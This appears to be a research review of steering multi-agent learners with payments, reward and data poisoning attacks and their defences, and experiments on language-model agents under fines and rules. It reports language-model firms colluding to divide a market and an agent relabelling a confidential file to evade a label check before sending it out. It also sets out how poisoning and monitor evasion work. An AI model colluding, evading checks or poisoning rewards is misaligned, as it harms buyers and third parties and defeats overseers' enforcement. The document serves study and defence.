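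Few games of interest pass this test. A game is unstable if it has a coarse correlated equilibrium with lower total welfare than its best pure Nash equilibrium, because some learners would settle on the worse one. The stag hunt is unstable for this reason. If both agents gather, either user can offer the other user's agent just over 2 for hunting beside a gatherer. The same user can make their own agent hunt by promising to pay the other agent whenever their own agent gathers. Both agents then hunt, and the payments taper off. Each user gains 3 per round, and the bystander loses 12. Forbidding outside controllers would therefore not protect the bystander if the agents' users could steer them instead.

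Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, neither player is worse off at an equilibrium of the payment choices than without payments. A player who was worse off could cancel the other's payments by sending them back. This argument fails with three or more players, because a player can't cancel payments between two others.

Steering bidders in an auction can harm the auctioneer. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 8. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the auctioneer receives 8 if both bid their true values. But the first bidder can pay the second a tiny amount to bid zero. The first bidder then wins the item at a price of zero, and the auctioneer's average revenue shrinks to zero.

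In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, many common learning rules also lead to a price of 8 without side payments. If only the first bidder makes side payments, its best policy is to give the second bidder 4 whenever that bidder bids zero. The bidders then earn 3.6 and 4 per round instead of 2 and 0. The bid distributions that Kolumbus and colleagues derive imply that the auctioneer receives about 1.8. Their simulations of 100,000 auctions closely matched these distributions.

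Side payments could also undermine an outside controller, though Kolumbus and colleagues do not include one in their model. Suppose a controller offers 10 to any agent that hunts while its partner gathers. This makes hunting dominant for both agents, so the controller expects to pay nothing. But the first agent's user can pay the second agent just over 1 for gathering while the first hunts. The second agent then earns slightly more than it would by hunting. The first collects 10 from the controller each round and keeps almost 9, compared with 5 from joint hunting. With an offer of 2.5, this scheme would not be worthwhile, because the first agent would keep less than 1.5.

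Users could also block an attempt to protect the bystander. Suppose the controller tries to bring the pair back to gathering by offering each agent 2 for gathering beside a hunter. One user can commit its own learner to hunting and pay the other agent just over 1 to hunt as well. That user then earns almost 4, compared with 2 from joint gathering.

### Attackers who falsify rewards

An attacker can also change the rewards that agents observe without changing what they actually gain or lose, which is called reward poisoning. Ma and colleagues treat it as the same mathematical problem as benevolent steering, where the goal is to make the target dominant while keeping the total change to the rewards small. Unlike a real payment, a false reward doesn't compensate the agents, and it can make them content with an outcome that hurts them.

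In Ma and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors, a no-regret learner that learns from its true results at least breaks even in the long run. In the simulation, the controller steered the first agent toward rock and the second toward paper, so that the first would lose every time. The agents played this pair of moves in 88% of 10 million rounds, at an average cost of 0.40 per round.

This target is harder to reach than silence in the prisoner's dilemma because it already gives one agent the worst possible result and the other the best. The attacker has to falsify the rewards at the target itself, by an amount that shrinks over time. If the agents' regret grows like √T, the bound on the total cost grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T. Restricting the attacker to the ordinary win, tie and loss rewards made almost no difference, so an agent that only checked whether its rewards looked normal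 would not have noticed the attack.

Attackers face stricter limits in games with several steps. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an attack efficient and successful if both the total amount of tampering and the number of departures from the target grow more slowly than the number of steps. They show that in some Markov games, an attacker who can change only rewards, basing each change on the current situation, cannot meet this standard even with full knowledge of the game. An attacker who can also override the agents' actions can meet it against any no-regret learners, without knowing the game in advance.

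An attacker may need to manipulate only one agent. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) considers strongly monotone games, which have a single equilibrium that many learning rules reach. The attacker knows one agent's payoffs and falsifies only what that agent observes. The victim changes its action, the others adapt, and the group settles away from the original equilibrium. The attacker chooses false payoffs that match the true ones at the victim's new best reply, so it has less to falsify as the agents settle.

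In the market that Yao and colleagues simulate, firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With ten firms, each produces about 16.4 units at equilibrium. If the attacker makes one firm believe that its best output is always 5 units lower than it really is, that firm ends up producing 7.3 units, because the others expand to 17.3 each in response. Its profit falls from 13.4 to 6.3, while each rival's rises from 13.4 to 14.9, so a rival would have a motive for such an attack.

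"Ruin" overstates this result. The theorem guarantees that the equilibrium moves, but the guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of agents grows, and the movement in Yao and colleagues' simulations shrank too. The attack can also require a lot of falsification before the average per round becomes small. Against the fastest learners they consider, the bound on total falsification over T rounds grows like T^(5/6), so halving the bound on the average takes 64 times as many rounds.

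### Attackers who change the data

Some agents learn from a fixed record of past play instead of by trial and error. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that edits the rewards in such a record. The attacker tries to make the target dominant in every game the agents might consider plausible after seeing the data. The agents then follow the target as long as they avoid dominated actions.

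This is close to k-implementation, where a controller promises payments during play and pays nothing for outcomes that never occur. An attacker that edits a record, however, must also change the rewards recorded for those outcomes, because the agents learn from them. Suppose a record contains each of the four outcomes of the stag hunt 100 times and the agents treat its average rewards as the true rewards. Making gathering dominant requires changing the recorded rewards by a total of just over 200, and making hunting dominant requires just over 400.

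The attacker also needs a record that includes every joint action in every situation. Otherwise, some learners can resist the attack. With many agents, such records are very large, and the cost of falsifying them can be high. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which the minimum cost is proportional to nA^(n−1) for n agents with A actions each. With two actions per agent and the same number of records of each outcome, this cost is 1,280 times as high for ten agents as for two.

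*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in two-agent zero-sum games, the attacker has an easier task if the agents look for a Nash equilibrium. It then only has to make the target the unique equilibrium, which for a pure target means that each agent would lose by deviating alone. If each agent has 10 actions, this condition involves 19 of the 100 outcomes. The record no longer has to cover every joint action, but the attacker needs a rough idea of how the agents estimate the game from data.

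The target doesn't have to be an equilibrium of the true game in either case. Agents that kept learning from their true rewards might discover the deception, but both papers assume agents learn only from the record.

### Whether every incentive is dual-use

A common reply is that any power over incentives can be used for good or harm. Governments, employers and people who offer bribes all change rewards, so the possibility of misuse is not an objection specific to steering. Several of the attack papers support this. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a benevolent party could use their method to improve social welfare, and Yao and colleagues suggest that a planner could improve a group's outcome by giving incentives to a single agent. Kolumbus and colleagues' results also support the reply, since self-interested users would start paying each other even without a controller.

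Contrary to the reply, some ways of changing rewards are more dangerous than others. In the stag hunt, a controller limited to payments cannot push an agent's long-run reward below 2. A controller that can fine the agents can hold one agent's reward at 0 by making it hunt alone, and so can an attacker that falsifies rewards. This is a reason to let a controller pay agents but not fine them, and to prevent anyone from falsifying the rewards that agents observe. These restrictions do not protect bystanders, whom the agents may harm whether they are steered by payments, fines or falsified rewards.

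The reply also leaves open how easily the agents can defend themselves. Ma and colleagues left defences to future work in 2021. In 2023, Wu and colleagues knew of none for their multi-agent setting and cited only defences for single agents.

### Safeguards

In one of these single-agent defences, *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts its target behaviour ahead by a certain margin. Alternatives that fall short of the target by exactly this margin are suspicious, because the attacker may have made them look worse than they are. The agent works out which true rewards could have led to the ones it sees, and chooses the behaviour with the best worst case across those possibilities.

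Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, an agent using their defence has a true score at least as high as its score under the false rewards. In an example with four states, the attacker's target had a true score of −0.42, the defence scored 0.03, and the best possible score was 0.34. In some environments, however, the defence can do worse than following the attacker's target.

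Yao and colleagues also tested slower learning as a defence for groups. The fastest version of the algorithm they studied still converges to the true equilibrium if the total falsification grows more slowly than T^0.75. A slower version converges if it grows more slowly than T^0.95. But the slower version needs about 1,000 times as many rounds to halve the bound on its squared error, while the faster one needs 4 times as many. The designer also needs an upper limit on the total falsification to choose the right speed.

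Both defences could interfere with good steering. Slow learners take longer to respond to a benevolent controller. Zhang and colleagues' scheme may put the target ahead by only a small bonus, which is the pattern that Banihashem and colleagues' agent treats as suspect. An agent would need some way to tell real payments from false rewards.

Capping individual payments does little to limit steering in simultaneous games, because the controller never has to pay an agent much more than the game's highest payoff in a round, whether the target is good or bad. In sequential games where the controller sees only the moves, a constant cap can make steering impossible. But in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, the cap prevents steering to the equilibrium with the highest total welfare.

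A limit on average spending is more selective. It prevents a controller that only makes payments from holding agents at outcomes they would otherwise leave, but the controller could still steer them to joint hunting, which harms the bystander. The limit would also fail to stop a controller that relied on threats, such as the mafia boss who spent 0.03 per round.

Disclosure would make secret attacks harder. Liu and Lai assume that the agents don't know an attacker exists, and Ma and colleagues restrict false rewards to ordinary values partly to avoid suspicion. Neither paper tests what agents would do if they knew. A plain no-regret learner would behave the same way, because it responds only to the rewards it receives. Disclosure would be more useful to regulators and bystanders, if it covered offers as well as payments. A controller that has brought two agents to joint hunting has almost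 no spending to report, but its standing offer still reveals its target.

Another safeguard is to have one party choose the target and another make the payments. Zhang and colleagues' basic scheme would allow this, because it takes the target as given. The agents' behaviour would reveal a payer that pursued a different target. Separating the roles is harder when the controller searches for its target while steering, because the objective is then part of the algorithm that sets the advice and payments. The evidence for this safeguard is only theoretical, and Zhang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all study a single controller that does both jobs.

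Separating the roles would restrain a selfish payer, but it would not correct an objective that leaves someone out. A person who chose the target without knowing about the bystander would still choose joint hunting. The bystander would need a say in that choice. If it had a veto, the agents would have to offer it at least 12 per round to accept joint hunting, which is twice their combined gain from hunting together.

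## Do language-model agents follow the incentives?

The agents in the steering theorems shift towards actions that have earned them more reward. An agent built on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, starts with habits from its training and usually receives its rewards as words and numbers in a text. Only experiments can show whether rewards change such an agent's behavior, and the answer depends on what "reward" means.

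### Three meanings of reward

During training, a reward is a score that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. This kind of learning is the closest match to the theory, and Huang and colleagues steered neural networks that learned this way towards the stag. A controller that could add to the training rewards of several language models as they learned together would be in roughly the position the theorems describe. But no convergence proof covers networks as large as language models, and few outsiders can change the rewards in a company's training run.

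A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Someone can state a payoff in the prompt, for example that joint hunting earns 5, but receiving that payoff does not change the weights. The model can learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. That could be enough for the theorems, because the definition of a no-regret learner depends only on the agent's choices. A game played only once provides no record to learn from, so a controller would have to rely on Monderer and Tennenholtz's assumption that agents avoid dominated actions.

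The system that runs a model can also impose sanctions, such as a fine, a suspension or the loss of a tool. A fine usually appears as another number in the model's prompt, so it is a described payoff that the system enforces. A suspension works even on an agent that ignores payoffs, because it takes away the agent's options. The theorems assume a controller that cannot forbid actions, so they don't cover suspensions or filters that block forbidden actions.

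A language-model system can also learn from its profits while the weights stay fixed. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), Tian simulated markets in which two agents each set the price of one product. After each set of markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the general advice given to both agents. By the third revision, each agent's profit was significantly closer to what it would have earned under a monopoly, although total profit had barely changed. The advice also worked in new markets. However, the steering theorems assume that each agent learns for itself, whereas here the same model wrote the advice for both.

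### Evidence on learning and payoffs

Some evidence suggests that language models are not no-regret learners. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues (2025) in which the models' regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the environment wasn't random. The steering theorems don't cover such agents. The 2026 paper also explores training a model to minimise regret directly as a remedy. It proves that, for a single-layer model, this training can arrive at an algorithm closely related to multiplicative weights. Commercial language models have many layers and much other training, so the proof doesn't carry over to them.

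Models also do not always act on their own predictions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asked models what they expected an opponent to do and compared their choices with the best reply to that expectation. For commercial models, the best reply would have earned more than the model's choice in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% of trials with three. A controller that adds an attractive option to a game may therefore cause more mistakes simply by giving agents more to choose from.

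Language-model agents can play differently when every payoff in a game is multiplied by the same number, although this shouldn't matter. Multiplicative weights is unaffected because it divides by the largest possible payoff. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with ten payoff scales and five languages. Cooperation changed with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt. With no payoff above 1, all five models cooperated more when prompted with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. A controller would therefore have to test payments in the units and language it planned to use.

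Direct tests of incentives give mixed results. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) applied payments, penalties and three other measures to 1,535 games and six models. Outcomes moved closer to the best total payoff. The share of outcomes that were Nash equilibria, 0.44 without any measure, fell by 0.05 with payments and 0.02 with penalties. It rose by 0.08 when the agents could exchange messages and by 0.10 when they could make contracts. *GT-HarmBench* notes that the fall may be desirable where the equilibria are bad for the group. But in the steering theorems, payments work by making the target an equilibrium, and these figures don't show that the agents cooperated for that reason.

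*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a punishment stage to a public goods game, in which agents decide how much to contribute to a common pot. After seeing the contributions, each agent could pay to reduce another's earnings. Punishment raises cooperation among people, but it did not raise cooperation among the agents at any model size tested. Some agents punished the most generous contributors, which gives the others no reason to contribute.

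A promised outcome may also fail to affect the quality of a model's work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models tasks such as writing an essay or a grant abstract. Each task came with a pair of prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, for example which group of people would be saved. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome compared the results. The paper reports a "utility-behavior gap" between what models prefer and what they do. A reward scheme based on a model's stated preferences could therefore offer an outcome the model prefers and get no extra effort.

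By contrast, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language models often follow clear incentives better than people do, and that matching mechanisms designed for self-interested participants worked more consistently with language-model agents. A matching mechanism uses the preferences each side reports to assign, for example, students to schools. Under some mechanisms honesty is a dominant choice, but people still misreport because they misunderstand the rules. These findings favour steering schemes that make the target dominant, since an agent then doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

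*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism. It considers agents that update their beliefs about the others from experience and choose a reply by sampling from those beliefs. If a game repeats forever, such agents eventually play a Nash equilibrium. The controller would still face the original problem in the stag hunt, because joint gathering is also an equilibrium there.

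### The case for incentives as a safety measure

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that developers can't make groups of agents safe through training alone. A model may acquire a goal its developers didn't intend, or set aside its written principles when they get in the way. Models that behave well individually may also collude. Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a mechanism design problem. They want to change the agents' surroundings, using monitoring, explicit norms, prizes and sanctions, until complying is each agent's best response.

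With this approach, an outside enforcer doesn't need to understand a model's weights and can apply the same rules to agents from competing companies. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, propose publishing the full list of rules and penalties and keeping a permanent log of every enforcement decision. An auditor could then see exactly why an agent was fined, which is rarely possible for a change in a model's weights.

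As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise it, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors, including hidden information and the inability to make binding commitments. Steering suits miscoordination better than collusion. Insurance against hunting alone solves a coordination failure, and the controller pays almost nothing once the agents hunt together. Collusion is harder because the agents already coordinate well and profit from it, so the controller has to make them give up profit.

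### The case against relying on them

Pierucci and colleagues' claim that models can acquire unintended goals partly weakens their case for fines and suspensions. A fine deters a model with such a goal only if losing money gets in the way of that goal. They cite arguments that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Such an agent would care about fines and suspensions, but it would have the same reasons to hide its conduct from the enforcer.

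*Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists practical obstacles to enforcement. An enforcer may be unable to tell which agent caused a coordinated outcome, or whether the coordination was harmful. Agents may learn to evade detection, and an owner can copy or modify a punished agent. Copying also undermines the theory, because regret is a sum over one agent's whole history. If the owner replaces a fined agent with a fresh copy whose prompt contains no record of the fine, the copy cannot learn from it.

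Supporters of institutional design also have reservations about sanctions. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers should test models together with the rules they will work under. It warns that enforcement can be costly and that one punishment can provoke another. It wants sanctions to be proportionate and reversible, and explicitly does not call for more punishment. Like any controller, an enforcer may also misjudge the agents' payoffs or enforce a rule that harms someone it has overlooked.

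### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their proposal in a Cournot market, where firms compete by choosing their output, as in Yao and colleagues' simulation. Two language models each ran a firm that could make up to 100 units per round, split between two products. Each firm could make a different product more cheaply. The prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit and a history of up to 30 earlier rounds. The firms couldn't talk to each other.

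In the earlier experiment that this one set out to replicate, each product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q was its total output, and each unit cost 40 or 50 to make. At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. It earns about 1,444, and buyers pay about 63 per unit. Under market division, a form of collusion, each firm makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other. It then earns 1,800, and buyers pay 70 per unit.

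No-regret learners would not keep dividing the market. A firm that also made 20 units of its rival's product would earn 200 more in that round, so firms that divide the market in every round have a regret of 200 per round. They have this regret even though they earn more than they would at the equilibrium, because regret ignores how the rival would react to the extra output. The steering theorems therefore do not cover language-model firms that divide a market, even though these firms are good at making money. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found that language-model agents tend to cooperate in a Cournot game if they have the opportunity, and buyers in such a market pay higher prices as a result.

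Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six model configurations. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. They did 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion, market division and artificially low output. In the third, a program monitored the market and could issue warnings, take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profits for the round, or suspend the firm.

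| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The average score fell under enforced sanctions in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

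The paper's condition for deterrence is pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With the payoffs above, colluding gains a firm about 356 per round and the lowest fine is 630, so that fine is enough if it follows collusion at least 56% of the time. In theory, the program should then rarely have to carry out the threat, as with the mafia boss in Ma and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. These firms, however, seem to have needed repeated punishment. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action against the firms in 81 of the 90 runs.

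### How the experiment scored collusion

The collusion score combines concentration, which is high when one firm makes most of a product, and specialisation, which is high when a firm puts most of its output into one product. A market scores higher the further it exceeds the Nash equilibrium on these measures. Both measures also triggered the sanctions, and the notices in the firms' prompts advised them to "diversify across commodities", so the firms had instructions to change what the experiment measured.

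Firms could collude without specialising. Suppose that, with the payoffs above, each firm makes 30 units of each product. Buyers pay 70, as they do under full market division, and each firm earns 1,500, which is more than the 1,444 it would earn by competing. But because neither firm specialises or dominates a product, this market would score 0, or "no evidence" of collusion. The monitoring program might still have caught these firms, because it also looked for outputs that stayed too similar. No run in any condition scored 0, which suggests that the firms didn't find this loophole.

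Profits fell by 16% under sanctions, but this doesn't show how much less the buyers paid, because fines come out of profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list as a limitation that agents might game the fixed thresholds, and they leave testing this to later work. They also chose the size of the fines and other settings partly by how well these reduced severe collusion in trial runs, but the reported results come from new runs.

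The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the text that came with them. Firms under sanctions received a notice every round with their current status, their penalties and advice on how to recover, while firms under the written ban read the same general text each time. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would have shown how much of the effect came from the fines.

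### When roles outweigh payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) puts payoffs in conflict with the roles that a prompt assigns. Four agents, an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly. In 41 scenarios, all four acting for the environment was a Nash equilibrium. In 12 others, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and the other three to let it happen. The prompts either described or omitted each agent's motives. They also either showed the payoffs for all 16 possible outcomes or only told a story from which an agent could infer them.

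When the prompts described the agents' motives, almost no group reached the polluting equilibrium, even with every payoff in view. Two of the four models reached it once the descriptions were gone and the payoffs were visible:

| Model | Polluting equilibrium: motives described, payoffs shown | Polluting equilibrium: no motives, payoffs shown | Green scenarios: no motives, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios: no motives, payoffs shown |
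|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | About 0% | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-32B | About 0% | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

The last two columns show how often the agents reached any equilibrium in the green scenarios, and these results are more troubling for steering. The payoffs there supported acting for the environment, so showing them should not have hurt agents that follow payoffs. But when shown them, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in only 16.6% of runs. Showing a model its payoffs evidently doesn't make it maximise them. The table of numbers and the instruction to act strategically may have prompted Qwen-32B to act selfishly, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

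The results come from small models, well behind the best ones of late 2026, and each agent had to make sense of 64 payoffs at once. Agents given no description of their motives still had a label such as "Activist". Manoranjan and Gaikwad didn't vary the size of the payoffs, so their results don't show whether a large enough payment would make an agent act against its role. A controller that could rewrite such agents' roles would probably steer them better by doing that first.

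### Rules that change behaviour at the same payoffs

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) shows that the wording of an offer matters a great deal for language models, although it doesn't matter in the steering theorems. Three agents with unequal resources had to contribute enough together to reach a threshold. If they fell short, a rule determined who was eliminated. Across seven models and 33,924 games, changing only this rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. A rule that eliminated the richest agent was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models.

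Changing the rule also changed the payoffs, so Chen ran a further test with GPT-5.1 that kept the payoffs fixed. When the text of the rule said that the poorest agent would be eliminated, the others let it happen in 81% of games. When the text didn't identify the victim, they let it happen in 22%. In repeated games, the anonymous wording only delayed the targeting. The agents learned the rule by watching who disappeared, and this made the outcome worse.

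*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first experiments from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. In the main study, a language model held a confidential file and had to find a specialist to work on it. Choosing a specialist at another organisation gave a payoff of 10, but sending the file there without approval broke a rule, and getting approval lowered the payoff to 9. When the prompt did not mention the rule, the violation rate rose from 0% to 20.8% as the payoff for choosing a specialist inside the organisation fell from 10 to 2. The payoffs influenced the models, but most runs ended without a violation.

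| Rule or safeguard | Violations in 384 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Automatic check of the file's current label | 22 |
| Automatic check of the file's original restriction | 0 |

The detailed written rule worked perfectly, whereas the written ban in the Cournot market had no reliable effect. One likely reason is that complying with the detailed rule required a smaller sacrifice. The model gave up 1 out of 10 by asking for approval, while a firm would have given up about a fifth of its profit by ending market division. The detailed rule also specified what to do instead, whereas the Cournot prompt instructed firms to maximise profit while forbidding a profitable strategy. The two tasks are very different, so this comparison doesn't test either explanation.

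The check of the current label shows how agents can adapt to enforcement. In all 22 violations, the model first transformed the file in a way that changed its label, for example by relabelling it, and then sent it outside. The prompt had explained which label the check would use but had not suggested looking for a loophole. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. Checking the original restriction closed the loophole. That check blocked forbidden attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of them the model then finished the task legitimately. The check prevented violations by force rather than by steering, since the model's payoffs stayed the same and it still tried the forbidden route.

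These runs test how a single agent follows rules, because only one language model made decisions in each. In a second POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity and no agent could receive more than 30. Telling the agents about this limit led a few of them to ask for exactly 30 when they needed less. In a separate comparison without a limit, efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825 when the prompt asked GPT-4.1 Mini agents to maximise everyone's welfare instead of their own payoff. It fell because some agents asked for enough to meet the whole group's needs. Abdullah X noticed this after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. If it is correct, giving language models a shared reward could make coordination worse.

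*House Rules* varied the rules of a small economy in which language-model agents played poker and sold code to one another. Agents made 12.2 purchases on average in three hours. Purchases rose to 32.0 under a subsidy of the kind the steering literature studies, in which buyers no longer had to pay but sellers still received their money. But removing public reviews, which changed no prices, cut purchases to 2.5. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) likewise found that changing the rules of exchange in a simulated market, with the same agents and payoffs, changed the results about as much as large differences between model families did. Part of an incentive's apparent effect may therefore come from the procedure around it.

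### Influence by message

A controller can also influence agents without changing their rewards. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà simulated 80 agents in a network where a few had many connections. Every ten steps, a language model proposed a campaign of messages to make the agents more cooperative. The researchers' program added variations and some deliberately manipulative alternatives, making six candidates in total, and a selection rule chose one. When the choice was based only on the expected rise in cooperation, the rule selected a fear-themed campaign all ten times, each aimed at the best-connected agents.

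The campaigns influenced the agents through messages, without offering them anything or changing their payoffs. They also differ from the advice in Zhang and colleagues' schemes, which agents follow because it is in their interest. The language model didn't come up with the fear campaigns. Its proposals used moral themes and factual claims, and the selection rule rejected them. The fault lay in the objective, which counted only cooperation.

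Cooperation reached 87% under this rule, compared with 77% when de Curtò and de Zarzà banned fear and misleading claims, penalised intense campaigns and weakened the effect of each message. But the 80 agents followed formulas and were not language models. One formula always made an agent more likely to cooperate as its exposure to messages increased, and another defined its autonomy as falling with exposure. The simulation illustrates how a careless objective can favour manipulation, but it provides no evidence that fear would work on people or on language models.

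### Responsibility in teams

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied failures that did not come from conflicting incentives. They gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

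With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part and leave the safety of the whole program to someone else. They were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. A safety bonus shared by the whole team might not have helped, since all nine agents were already working towards the same safety goal.

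Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Combining this with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, combining the two measures was again the most reliable approach, but the lack of one responsible programmer explained less of the gap.

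Appointing a safety lead is more like assigning a role, as in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's games, than like offering a payment. It gives an agent a job, and language models seem to respond to that more dependably than to a payoff in a table. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and no agent in their teams could gain at the others' expense. Two firms that profit from dividing a market would have a reason to ignore a safety lead, or to appoint one that would let them continue.
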